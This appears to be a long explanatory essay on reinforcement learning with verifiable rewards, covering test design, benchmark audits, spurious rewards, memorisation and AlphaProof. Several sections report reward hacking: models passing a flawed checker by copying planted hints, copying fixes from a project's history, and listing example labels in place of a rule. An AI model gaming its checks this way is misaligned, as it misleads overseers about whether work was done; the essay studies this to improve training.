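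On a computer that performs a billion steps a second, the first program needs 10 seconds and the second needs about 0.002. A two-second limit rules out the first without requiring sorting. A third program, which records the numbers it has read and looks up each new one, would pass too. The size of the input matters as much as the limit. With 40,000 numbers, comparing each with every other takes 1.6 billion steps and finishes in time.

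DeepSeek's team made tests of this kind deliberately while preparing example solutions for R1. It collected 5,151 problems from the contest site Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, another contest site. The original tests for these problems are not public, so the team had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs to generate new ones. It prompted the model for varied and adversarial inputs, large enough to make incorrect programs exceed the time limit, and included a worked example. The example task is to count certain substrings (unbroken stretches) of a string of letters, and the generators produce long random strings, one letter repeated throughout, and two letters in alternation. A string of 100,000 letters has about 5 billion substrings, so a program that examines them one by one will run out of time.

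The team then ran programs known to be correct and threw out any test those programs failed. From the rest, it selected the tests that exposed faults in submissions known to be wrong. These tests are good at catching the mistakes in those submissions, but a model in training may make others. DeepSeek describes this procedure only for R1's example solutions, although its tests for reinforcement learning also covered speed.

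A checker can measure a finished program's speed without looking at how the model wrote the code, so a time limit is part of the specification of success under the definitions used here. But the person who sets the limit usually already knows a fast method. The author of a contest problem chooses 100,000 numbers because sorting them fits within the time limit, while comparing every pair would take too long. Contest problems also state their limits, so a solver who reads "up to 100,000 numbers, two seconds" can tell that the obvious method is too slow and roughly how much faster the right one must be.

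How much a time limit hints at the method depends on whether anyone needs the speed. A company that checks customer records for duplicates every few seconds can't use a program that takes ten seconds, and it would set the same limit even if nobody had yet invented sorting. In a contest, nobody needs the output, and the organizers set the limit to make contestants find the better method. A developer who wanted fast programs without knowing what was possible could increase the reward for each second saved. The developer would have to decide how much a second is worth, which is a question only about success.

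### Tests that demand one particular solution

Tests can also reject correct programs for reasons no user would care about. The best evidence comes from two audits of benchmarks, which are used for evaluation, not training. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 bugs from public Python projects, each with the two sets of tests described above. Expert engineers selected them from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each problem, partly to remove unfair tests.

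OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review of 138 of the benchmark's problems, which the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand particular implementation details | 35.5% | 49 |
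| Tests check functions that the description does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

In one of the 49 cases, the model has to add support for type annotations, which are notes in the code about what kind of value each variable holds, to a tool that draws diagrams of code. The tests begin by importing a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A model that solves the problem with a function of another name fails before any test checks its work. In one of the 26, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once, and the tests cover all three although the description covers only one.

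Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has described the benchmark's error rate as relatively low. OpenAI's figure of 59.4% covers only problems that were hard for its model, so the two judgements are closer than they seem. The 82 faulty problems are about 16% of all 500, though any faults in the other 362 would raise that share.

Tests that require a name missing from the task description reward memory of the project. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention. In its reasoning, the model recalled that the project had introduced this parameter in about that version. Its solution passed the tests, but an equally skilled programmer with no memory of the project would have failed.

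In the same article, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it withdrew the recommendation some months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark's 731 public problems. An automated filter flagged 286 of them. After software agents examined these and a researcher made the final decisions, 200 were judged broken, or 27.4% of the 731. Engineers who reviewed the same 286 judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. Tests that require unstated implementation details were again among the main faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives a small example where the task description called for one space and the hidden test required two.

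The audit of Pro also found the opposite fault, tests that let an incomplete fix pass. The agents chose this as the problem for 4.1% of the benchmark, and the engineers chose it for 9.4%. Such tests are easy to overlook because they produce no failure to investigate.

OpenAI attributes much of the problem to how the tests were written. Programmers wrote them to confirm a particular change to a project, often after a long discussion with colleagues, and had no reason to allow for other solutions. The bug-fixing problems in DeepSeek's training data also rely on tests from real projects. Nobody has published an audit of those tests, but they may have the same faults. If a test required a name the problem doesn't give and every attempt failed, the problem would have no effect under GRPO. If the model occasionally guessed the name, training would reward the guess.

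### A language model as judge

Where rules cannot compare answers reliably, developers sometimes use a language model as the checker. DeepSeek did so after the first round of reinforcement learning for R1, when it gathered about 600,000 worked solutions for the model to imitate. Its rules could not mark some of the problems, so it used DeepSeek-V3 to judge the attempts at those. DeepSeek did not use this judge to train R1-Zero.

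The prompt contains a question, a reference answer and the answer to evaluate. The judge must write an analysis, then give one of two labels. An answer is "correct" if it "fully aligns with the reference answer in both reasoning process and final conclusion". It is "incorrect" if it has major errors in the conclusion or key reasoning steps, or completely misses the point of the question.

A judge that follows this prompt applies a process reward in all but name. If the reference includes a worked solution, a sound proof by another route does not fully align with it, yet it contains no error either, so neither label fits. A strict judge would then discard right answers because of their method, and R1 would learn from examples that resemble the reference. If the reference is only a final result, the judge has no reasoning to compare and has to rely on its own idea of a good argument. Rules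 that match a final answer leave the route open in both cases. (Judges that work from a list of criteria, for tasks with no reference answer at all, raise further difficulties.)

### When training rewards wrong answers

A checker that rejects a correct answer withholds a reward the model should have received. If it accepts a wrong answer, it rewards a mistake, and training then makes that mistake more common. Reward hacking in RLVR usually begins this way. Verma describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

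Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse how this happens with a checker that stays the same throughout training. They assume that the checker accepts every correct reply, so that its only errors are wrong replies that it also accepts, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of replies that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted replies that are hacks. The share of correct replies is then

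p_G = p(1 − q).

Training raises p, the share of replies that pass the checker. Correct replies and hacks that pass earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to limit q, the share of passing replies that are hacks. Suppose 60% of replies pass and half of those are hacks, so 30% of all replies are correct. If training raises p to 70% and q to 55%, the share of correct replies rises to 31.5%. If q instead rises to 60%, that share falls to 28%, although the reward rises by the same amount. The share of correct replies falls while reward rises whenever p times the increase in q exceeds (1 − q) times the increase in p.

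Moya and colleagues also derive when q grows. Let s_G, s_H and s_N be the changes to the model's parameters that most quickly raise the (log) probability of correct replies, hacks and rejected replies. Then q grows exactly when

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0.

The first term is positive if a change that favours correct replies over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct replies. This can happen, for example, if both kinds of accepted reply end in the same way and the hack is easier to write. The second term is never negative, and it grows with q because more of the training signal comes from hacks when they make up more of the accepted replies. Hacking can therefore reinforce itself. In the researchers' simplest simulations, correctness and reward improved together when 10% of accepted replies were hacks at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then declined, and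 at 50% it declined throughout the recorded period. A model's habits before training can therefore determine whether a given flaw in the checker does any harm.

They tested this on Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model, with the task of replacing digits in a sequence by given rules. A reply is correct only if every digit is right, but the checker checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so a model could pass by copying it. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct replies, 30% wrong replies that the checker accepts, and 40% replies that it rejects. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the replies to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Because the researchers had planted both the hint and the habit of copying it, the result shows how completely training can lead a model to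 exploit a flaw, but it is weak evidence of how often models would find one unaided.

The rest of their analysis asks whether the training run itself could reveal the problem. Imagine a second designer who really does care only about the last two digits. For this designer every accepted reply is correct. Both designers would use the same checker, run the same training and end up with the same record of prompts, replies and rewards, so nothing in the record can show whose goal the model is meeting. Moya and colleagues turn this argument into three proofs:

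- No alarm based on the record can detect hacks, because it would go off just as often when there were none.
- No program based on the record can guarantee to label an accepted reply correctly. Under some definition of correctness that fits the checker, it is wrong at least half the time.
- No adjustment to training based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also risking fewer correct replies.

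The proofs allow any definition of correctness that agrees with the checker's rejections, including definitions that nobody would hold. In the digit task, the prompts state the rules, and a person who compared a few replies with those rules would soon notice the copied hints. That person would be using what they know of the designers' intent, which the checker's verdicts do not contain. The proofs therefore rule out a guarantee from the verdicts alone, but not a good guess by someone who understands the task.

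The researchers supply this knowledge through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted reply is correct. Their method makes the audited hacks less likely, and it adjusts the change so that the share of accepted replies keeps growing at the same rate. Since every accepted reply is either correct or a hack, any fall in hacks must be matched by a rise in correct replies. The model reached 97.2% correct on new prompts when the researchers audited every accepted reply, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter. Each audit only corrects the definition of success for one reply, without showing the model how to replace digits.

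The method's guarantee assumes that the checker never rejects a correct reply, but Xu and colleagues found that maths checkers often do. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption, the total number of correct replies can fall even while hacks decline, if the model loses correct replies that the checker rejects faster than it gains ones that the checker accepts.

### Closing loopholes one at a time

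Developers usually deal with hacks by changing the checker. In Epoch AI's newsletter in 2026, Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks. Interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task, even though models had become less prone to it over the previous year. One founder said "it takes many many iterations to check against reward hacking". A well-made task often costs between $200 and $2,000. The main obstacle to producing more is supervising the people who write and check them.

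Most repairs to a checker only state success more accurately. Someone who adds a list of negative numbers to the tests for the largest-number program always wanted the program to handle such lists but hadn't said so. Likewise, someone who asks a model to infer a rule from labelled examples doesn't want a list of each example's label. Moya and colleagues cite an experiment in which models trained with RLVR often gave such lists, because the checker tested answers only on the given examples. Zhao and colleagues had already avoided this flaw by holding back half of the examples. Hidden examples test whether the rule is right, regardless of the reasoning that led to it.

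Other repairs forbid certain methods. One researcher told Barber and Denain that a model might look up the solution or inspect later versions of the project, where the bug has already been fixed. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models had copied fixes from the project's history. Better tests would not catch a copied fix, because the fix is correct. The remedy is to hide the history, which rules out a method that produces correct results.

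The designers have a good reason to restrict how the model may work. Another programmer had already fixed the bug, and they wanted a model that could fix the next one. Copying the existing fix doesn't teach a model to do that. But the checker can only score the old bug, so the designers have to express the rest of their goal through restrictions on method. In this case they add their knowledge of method late, after a model's behavior has shown that the tests alone did not describe the goal.

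Both sorts of repair begin when someone reads a reply that earned the reward and recognises that it should not have. This is the kind of audit that Moya and colleagues recommend, except that the repaired checker then applies the correction to every later attempt. Repairs therefore cover only the exploits people have noticed so far, and a stronger model may find ones that the last model could not.

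## Uninformative rewards and what the base model already knew

Even a faulty checker gives a model some information about which answers are right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, removed this information, and some models still improved nearly as much as they did with a proper checker. Such a reward can't have taught these models how to solve problems, so the obvious explanation is that they drew on what they had learned before reinforcement learning.

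### Rewards without the right answer

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the larger of the two Qwen mathematics models in the template experiments. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for giving a reply 1 point or 0.

| What earned the point | Score on 500 MATH problems | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.4% | |
| The right answer | 78.5% | 29.1 |
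| The untrained model's most common answer | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Anything in a box | 63.2% | 13.8 |

The researchers had the untrained model attempt each problem 64 times to find its most common answer. For the wrong-answer reward, they kept only the problems on which that answer was wrong and rewarded replies that repeated it, so a right answer earned nothing. They suggest this still helped because many wrong answers are close to the right one, so a reply that reaches them may reason correctly most of the way, and because a reply can match an answer only if it states one that the program can read.

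Other families of models responded differently. Shao and colleagues repeated the training on eight more models: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, four of Meta's Llama models and two OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI. Both Qwen models improved clearly with every reward except the coin toss. The OLMo models improved significantly only when the reward depended on right answers, and most of the Llama models got no better or got worse with the uninformative rewards. The researchers think that models of the same family behave alike because they learned from similar text.

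The gains also depend on the starting score. The 49.4% is the model's score with Qwen's own template. In the template experiments, the same model got 69.0% of 500 MATH problems right with no template and no training. The coin-toss reward therefore brought it less than two points above 69.0%, while the right-answer reward brought it more than nine points above. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise *Spurious Rewards* and six other papers for weak baselines. They found that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below its own starting model when the starting model was tested properly.

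The correct-answer reward clearly outperformed the others on AIME 2025, a contest held after all of these models were pretrained. The other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

Much of the gain from uninformative rewards came from a habit that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already had. In 65% of its replies to the MATH problems, it wrote a Python program as part of its solution and predicted the program's output, although it couldn't run the code. It got 60.9% of these replies right and 28.0% of the others. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the others, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) After training with random rewards, 95.6% of its replies contained Python.

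The researchers could bring out the habit without any training by making every reply begin "Let's solve this using Python", which raised the model's score from 49.4% to 64.4%. Because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct did not have this habit, the same sentence lowered its score from 36.8% to 15.2%.

When the researchers rewarded right answers instead, Python use rose at first, then fell as the model became better at reasoning in ordinary language. The model also kept improving when they rewarded only right answers that contained no Python, whereas the reward for including a box stopped helping under the same ban. Rewarding right answers therefore did more than strengthen the model's habit of using Python.

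### How random rewards can strengthen a habit

Random rewards should teach a model nothing under GRPO. If a coin toss sets each reward, any attempt is as likely to score above its group's average as below it, so the updates should cancel over many attempts. This holds even if most of the model's answers are right, because most of the answers penalised by the coin toss are then right too.

Clipping prevents the pushes from cancelling. Suppose ε is 0.2. Once a token's probability is more than 1.2 times what it was when the model wrote the attempt, a positive advantage no longer raises it, but a negative one still lowers it. Once the probability is less than 0.8 times its old value, only a positive advantage still has an effect. With random rewards, clipping therefore tends to return each token to its old probability.

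Clipping can push the probability of some tokens in only one direction. A token with an old probability of 50% has limits of 40% and 60%, and clipping can pull it back from either side. A token with an old probability of 85% has limits of 68% and 102%. No probability can reach 102%, so the only systematic push on this token is upwards. The same holds for every token whose old probability was above 1/1.2, or about 83%. Random rewards therefore make the model more certain of tokens it was already nearly certain to write.

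Shao and colleagues tested this explanation by switching clipping off in three ways. Random rewards then brought no reliable improvement within 650 steps, although some runs improved or worsened by chance. They left the exact mechanism to later work in the first version of their paper, from June 2025, but the abstract of the February 2026 revision gives clipping as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing how varied a model's output is.

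This bias comes from the algorithm, so it may also add to the gains of a model that trains with a proper checker. If the model's strongest habits are good ones, some of its improvement would have happened with any reward. The summary of *Spurious Rewards* for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, recommends that researchers also train with a meaningless reward as a control and compare results across several model families.

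### Remembered problems and fresh ones

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected a less flattering explanation, that the Qwen models had seen the test problems and their solutions in pretraining. To test this, they gave models only the beginning of each problem and let them continue. One problem in MATH asks for how many integers n > 1 the number 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B continued with a different question.

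The table shows how often two models reproduced the rest of a problem word for word after reading its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, a contest for school students | 42.2% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 edition | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the MATH problems when given only 60% of the question. On the last two tests, which appeared after the Qwen2.5 models, it recalled problems no better than Llama did. Many results in earlier sections are scores of Qwen2.5 models on MATH or AIME 2024, including the 48.1% of Hu and colleagues' largest model. If the larger Qwen models have also memorized these problems, such scores overstate how well they solve new ones. Comparisons between two models trained from the same base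 model are safer, because both start with the same problems memorized.

Wu and colleagues then repeated the training on problems that no model could have seen before. A program generated random arithmetic expressions from whole numbers up to 100 and from fractions, squares and cubes made with them. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step expressions and, in a separate run, on 700 ten-step ones. The model improved steadily when rewarded for correct answers. With random rewards, training was unstable, and the model made small gains on five-step problems but none on ten-step ones. Rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined its performance.

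The reward for accurate answers did not simply mark them right or wrong. Most of the answers are long decimals, which the model almost never matched exactly, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it too little to learn from. The researchers used a graded reward instead. For a model's answer a and the correct answer b, it is

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1),

where ε here is a tiny constant that avoids division by zero. One of their expressions equals 8586.000365. An answer of 8586 earns 0.9998, an answer of 8580 earns about 0.5, and an answer of 100 earns almost nothing. Nobody told the model how to calculate, but people decided how much a near miss was worth, which let the model improve before it could get an answer exactly right.

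Wu and colleagues conclude that meaningless rewards help Qwen models because of leaked problems, not mathematical ability. The evidence that the model remembers MATH is strong, but the fresh arithmetic also differs from MATH in having no wording to interpret, and they found that the model is typically much less certain of its answers to ten-step problems. By their own account of clipping, random rewards would have little effect on uncertain answers, whether or not the model had seen the problems before.

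Shao and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when the numbers in familiar problems change but stops using Python when the problems are retold as different stories, which recalled answers can't explain. The model may therefore remember methods associated with familiar wording as well as particular answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers of the model that it holds responsible for a switch from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. It treats questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, so it assumes some of what Wu and colleagues set out to show. Whether the model recalls answers or methods, it learned them from text rather than from the reward.

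### Four habits, and where a model gets them

Rewarding correct answers can strengthen a habit only if the model already shows it occasionally. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested how much this matters using Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

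The researchers looked for four habits in the models' replies, which this puzzle can illustrate:

- Verification is checking a result, for example that 30 − 25 + 3 is 8 and that 8 × 4 is 32.
- Backtracking is giving up an approach that fails. A player might start with 30 + 25 = 55, find that 3 and 4 can't turn it into 32, and try something else.
- Subgoal setting is breaking the problem into parts, such as making 8 first.
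- Backward chaining is working back from the target: 32 is 4 × 8, so the other three numbers have to make 8.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two base models of about 3 billion parameters, received the same reinforcement learning for 250 steps. Both started with similarly low scores. After about 30 steps, Qwen began to write much longer and more accurate replies, and it ended at about 60%, while Llama ended at about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed all four habits far more often than Llama did. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters showed them more often than the small one, but it still rarely backtracked.

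To teach Llama the habits, the researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed chosen habits, fine-tuned Llama on them, and repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. It stayed at about 30% to 35% with two control sets, one with empty reasoning and the other with placeholder text as long as the real solutions, so the extra length alone did not help.

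Examples whose answers were all wrong worked just as well as examples with right answers, as long as they showed the habits. The wrong examples gave the model almost no information about what success looks like, but a good deal about how to work on a problem. When the examples showed all four habits, training with the reward then strengthened backtracking and verification and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. Each of the weakened habits survived, however, when the examples paired it only with backtracking.

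Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages, which did not involve Countdown but were selected to contain more of the four habits. The model then improved in reinforcement learning as Qwen had. People can therefore teach a model methods by choosing its pretraining text, without writing any examples for the task.

These experiments cover two small models and one game, in which it helps to try many combinations and give up on bad ones. A 250-step training run also can't show that Llama would never have found the habits by itself. The experiments do show that models with different habits can get very different results from the same reward, problems and algorithm.

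DeepSeek's results also support this, since its two smaller base models did not improve on AIME. DeepSeek-V3-Base did, but its training text included OpenAI answers from the web, so R1-Zero may only have recovered a way of reasoning found in those answers. DeepSeek's team tested this possibility with Qwen2-Math-7B, which can't have learned from the answers of o1, OpenAI's first model to reason at length before answering, because Alibaba released it before o1 came out. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, Qwen2-Math-7B scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version.

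This is good evidence that a model can learn to reason in this way without examples from another reasoning model. It does not show that the reward supplied the method, because Qwen2-Math-7B specialises in mathematics and had been trained on a great many solutions written by people. Qwen2-Math-7B is also no larger than the smaller of DeepSeek's two failed models, so size can't be the only thing that matters. If its training data included some of the AIME 2024 problems, as Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparently did, part of the rise could be recall, but the instruction-tuned version would have been able to recall much the same material and still scored only 7.9%.

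### One attempt and many attempts

Training could still have taught these models methods that were not in the base model at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for such methods by giving base models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the model's pass rate on a problem is p, the chance of this is

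1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model with a low pass rate can solve most problems if it has enough attempts, so the measure separates what a model can do occasionally from what it does reliably. The table shows the difference for a made-up test with two problems, where training raises the pass rate on problem A from 10% to 60% but lowers it on problem B from 1% to zero.

| Attempts per problem | Base model, average share solved | Trained model, average share solved |
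|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 16 | 48% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. For mathematics and programming, they compared base models with versions that other teams had trained, including the DAPO model and those of Zeng and colleagues. For problems with pictures, they trained a model themselves. With one attempt per problem, the trained models did better, by as much as 30 points on AIME 2024. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On one science and mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version after 128 attempts at each.

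The models also solved mostly the same problems before and after training. Of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 at least once and its trained version solved 19, all among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one solved 20, including one the starting model missed.

With enough attempts, though, a model can also guess. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Yue and colleagues allowed 1,024 attempts per problem on this test, and that many random guesses would include the right answer on 64% of problems. Because of this risk, they removed the AIME problems that a model could guess and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had a sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model to four of six. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing rarely works.

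One of the solutions that they print as correct shows how difficult such checks are. The problem gives the number of residents who own a ring (195), golf clubs (367), a spade (562) and candy hearts (900), and asks how many own all four. Without any reinforcement learning, the base model twice rejects its result as impossible and starts again. It then adds the four numbers and gets 1,924, although the sum is 2,024. Later it writes 805 where its own figures give 905. The two mistakes cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. A checker that tests only the final answer would accept this solution, and the researchers who read it also accepted it.

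Yue and colleagues' own tables also support the claim that training left the range of problems a model could solve almost unchanged, which is more modest than the claim that base models always win. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms and gave the base model and each trained version 256 attempts per problem. On problems like those in training, the base model solved 69.1% and the trained versions between 67.0% and 69.7%. On MATH, the base model solved 96.2% and the trained versions between 96.4% and 97.4%. By contrast, training more than doubled the scores for a single attempt. When training with GRPO continued to 450 steps, the share solved within 256 attempts fell to 63.9% on problems like those in training, while the score for one attempt kept rising.

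They also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions. For two AIME problems, those solutions were about as probable under the base model as its own most likely ones. This is only two problems, but the result fits the rest of the evidence that training mostly selects among things the base model can already do.

A model that learned from DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions, by contrast, stayed ahead of its base model however many attempts both had. In these experiments, examples of a stronger model's method let a model solve problems that its base model could not, while rewards for correct answers mostly made a model more reliable.

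The base model may not be a fixed limit. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for at most 450 steps, while R1-Zero trained for 10,400. More attempts at each question during training helped the trained model slightly at large k, and the researchers leave open whether much larger runs would overtake the base model. The tasks may also matter. On the fresh arithmetic, accurate rewards took Qwen2.5-Math-7B above the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Sixteen is far fewer than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues allowed, but a model that only became more consistent probably would not beat its earlier best. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum can take a model beyond its base model.

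### Sutton's objection to starting from human text

Sutton objects to the starting model itself. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models learn to mimic people and do not learn from the consequences of what they do. He thinks whether they are a case of the bitter lesson is an interesting question, because they use enormous amounts of computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as general methods overtook hand-built knowledge in chess and Go.

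Patel suggested that imitating people gives a model a reasonable idea of how to approach problems, so it gets some answers right and developers can then train it on experience. Sutton disagreed. He argued that knowledge can serve as a starting point only if there is a truth to test it against, and that a model that predicts text has no goal that would make one reply better than another.

This argument is strong against a base model with no further training, but much weaker once a checker is in place, because the checker defines which replies are right and can test every habit the model took from human writing. Sutton accepts this kind of knowledge in reinforcement learning, where people can supply a first idea of what to do and the reward shows whether it was any good. He also told Patel that mathematics problems "are different", because solving them is closer to planning than to learning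 how the physical world behaves, and a system can have the goal of finding a proof. His objection therefore applies least to reasoning models that learn from checked mathematics. These models also follow the older advice to put knowledge of method in the initial policy and keep it out of the reward.

Patel then asked why developers could not begin with language models and add experience later. Sutton granted that in every case of the bitter lesson one could have started with human knowledge, and that "there's never any reason why that has to be bad". But he said that in practice it had always turned out badly, and guessed that this was because people become attached to the approach built on human knowledge. This explanation is about researchers, and would hold even if the starting model did not harm learning.

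Yue and colleagues suggest how the starting model could hold training back. Nearly everything a language model writes during training is something its pretraining made likely, so the checker mostly grades familiar approaches. Attempts that depart far from these usually turn into nonsense and earn nothing, and training then makes them even rarer. If Sutton is right that human knowledge holds systems back, this is one way it could happen without any mistake by the developers.

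The same researchers explain why a language model could hardly learn this way without pretraining. A game-playing program that starts with random moves still finishes its games and gets a result. A language model that starts with random text almost never reaches a right answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it would write a particular sequence of four tokens once in 10²⁰ attempts, and R1-Zero's training run had about 5 million. For this kind of task, pretraining on human writing lets the model produce answers the checker can reward.

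As a remedy, Yue and colleagues propose better exploration methods, along with tasks in which the model acts repeatedly and sees the results before it answers. They cite Silver and Sutton's essay on experience for the second proposal. Training on such tasks would still start from a language model, but the model would also learn from the consequences of its actions, which Sutton thinks its training text cannot provide.

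## Proofs and other tasks without a checkable final answer

Sutton gave finding a proof as an example of a goal that a mathematical system can have. The usual form of RLVR cannot reward that goal, because a problem that asks for a proof already states the conclusion, and a checker that read only the last line would accept any reply that repeated it. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1-Zero's training data for this reason.

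Suppose the problem is to prove that n² + n is even for every whole number n. One solver factors the expression as n(n + 1) and points out that one of two consecutive numbers is always even. Another treats even and odd n separately. A third checks n from 1 to 10 and concludes that the claim always holds. Only the first two replies are proofs, but all three end with the same true sentence, so a checker has to judge the steps to tell them apart.

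A proof consists of its reasoning, so the reward has to depend on the reasoning, which R1-Zero's reward ignored. This weakens the division between specifying success and specifying the method but doesn't remove it entirely, because a checker can reject the third reply without preferring either of the other two. Judging whether the steps are valid specifies success, while preferring the factored form would add knowledge of method. How well people can keep the two apart depends on who or what does the judging.

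### Formal proof and AlphaProof

Lean is a computer language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can check every step. Users usually build a proof from tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved. Lean accepts more than one proof that "P and Q" implies "Q and P". A user can write a function that takes the two parts and returns them in the other order, or use two tactics, one that introduces the assumption and one that simplifies the goal with it.

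AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, learns to write such proofs. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, treat proving much like the games AlphaZero played. The state is what remains to be proved in Lean, and a move is a tactic. An attempt ends when Lean confirms a complete proof or the computing budget runs out. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests tactics and estimates the length of the rest of the proof, and a tree search uses both to decide what to try.

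AlphaProof learned a good deal of human mathematics before it received any reward. It trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's public library. Reinforcement learning needed far more problems than people had written in Lean, so a language model translated about 1 million problems in ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Even a bad translation was useful for training, because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove it and Lean could check either result.

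On a new problem, AlphaProof can search for longer or continue its reinforcement learning on variants of that problem. The table shows the share of problems it solved with different amounts of computing per problem. TPUs are Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | Past International Mathematical Olympiad problems, without geometry | Putnam competition for undergraduates |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
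| Search, 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

At the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof proved three of the six problems, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. Each proof took two to three days of training on variants of the problem. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems.

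Several problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For these, the team had a Gemini language model guess hundreds of answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. In ordinary RLVR a lucky guess earns the full reward, but here it only supplied a statement that AlphaProof had to prove.

Experts translated the olympiad problems into Lean by hand, and Lean cannot check whether a translation matches the original. People also supplied the definitions, theorems and ready-made tactics in Mathlib, and the AlphaProof team added about 100 elementary theorems and some tactics of its own. AlphaProof did not attempt the geometry problem because Mathlib lacked what this kind of geometry needs. Mathlib does not dictate the method of proof, but it makes some proofs much shorter than others.

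AlphaProof's reward also favors shorter proofs, though length has no bearing on validity. It subtracts one point for every tactic, except that when a tactic splits a goal into several parts, only the longest part counts. Two proofs that each use one tactic to split a goal in two and six to finish the parts can therefore score differently. The score is −(1 + 3) = −4 if the parts take three tactics each, and −(1 + 5) = −6 if they take one and five. Hubert and colleagues chose this rule partly because it encourages splitting a goal into parts of similar difficulty, so the reward includes some guidance on how to prove things.

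### Weak specifications and partial credit

In the programming language Dafny, the author writes a contract for each piece of code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it on every possible input, though the contract itself can be wrong.

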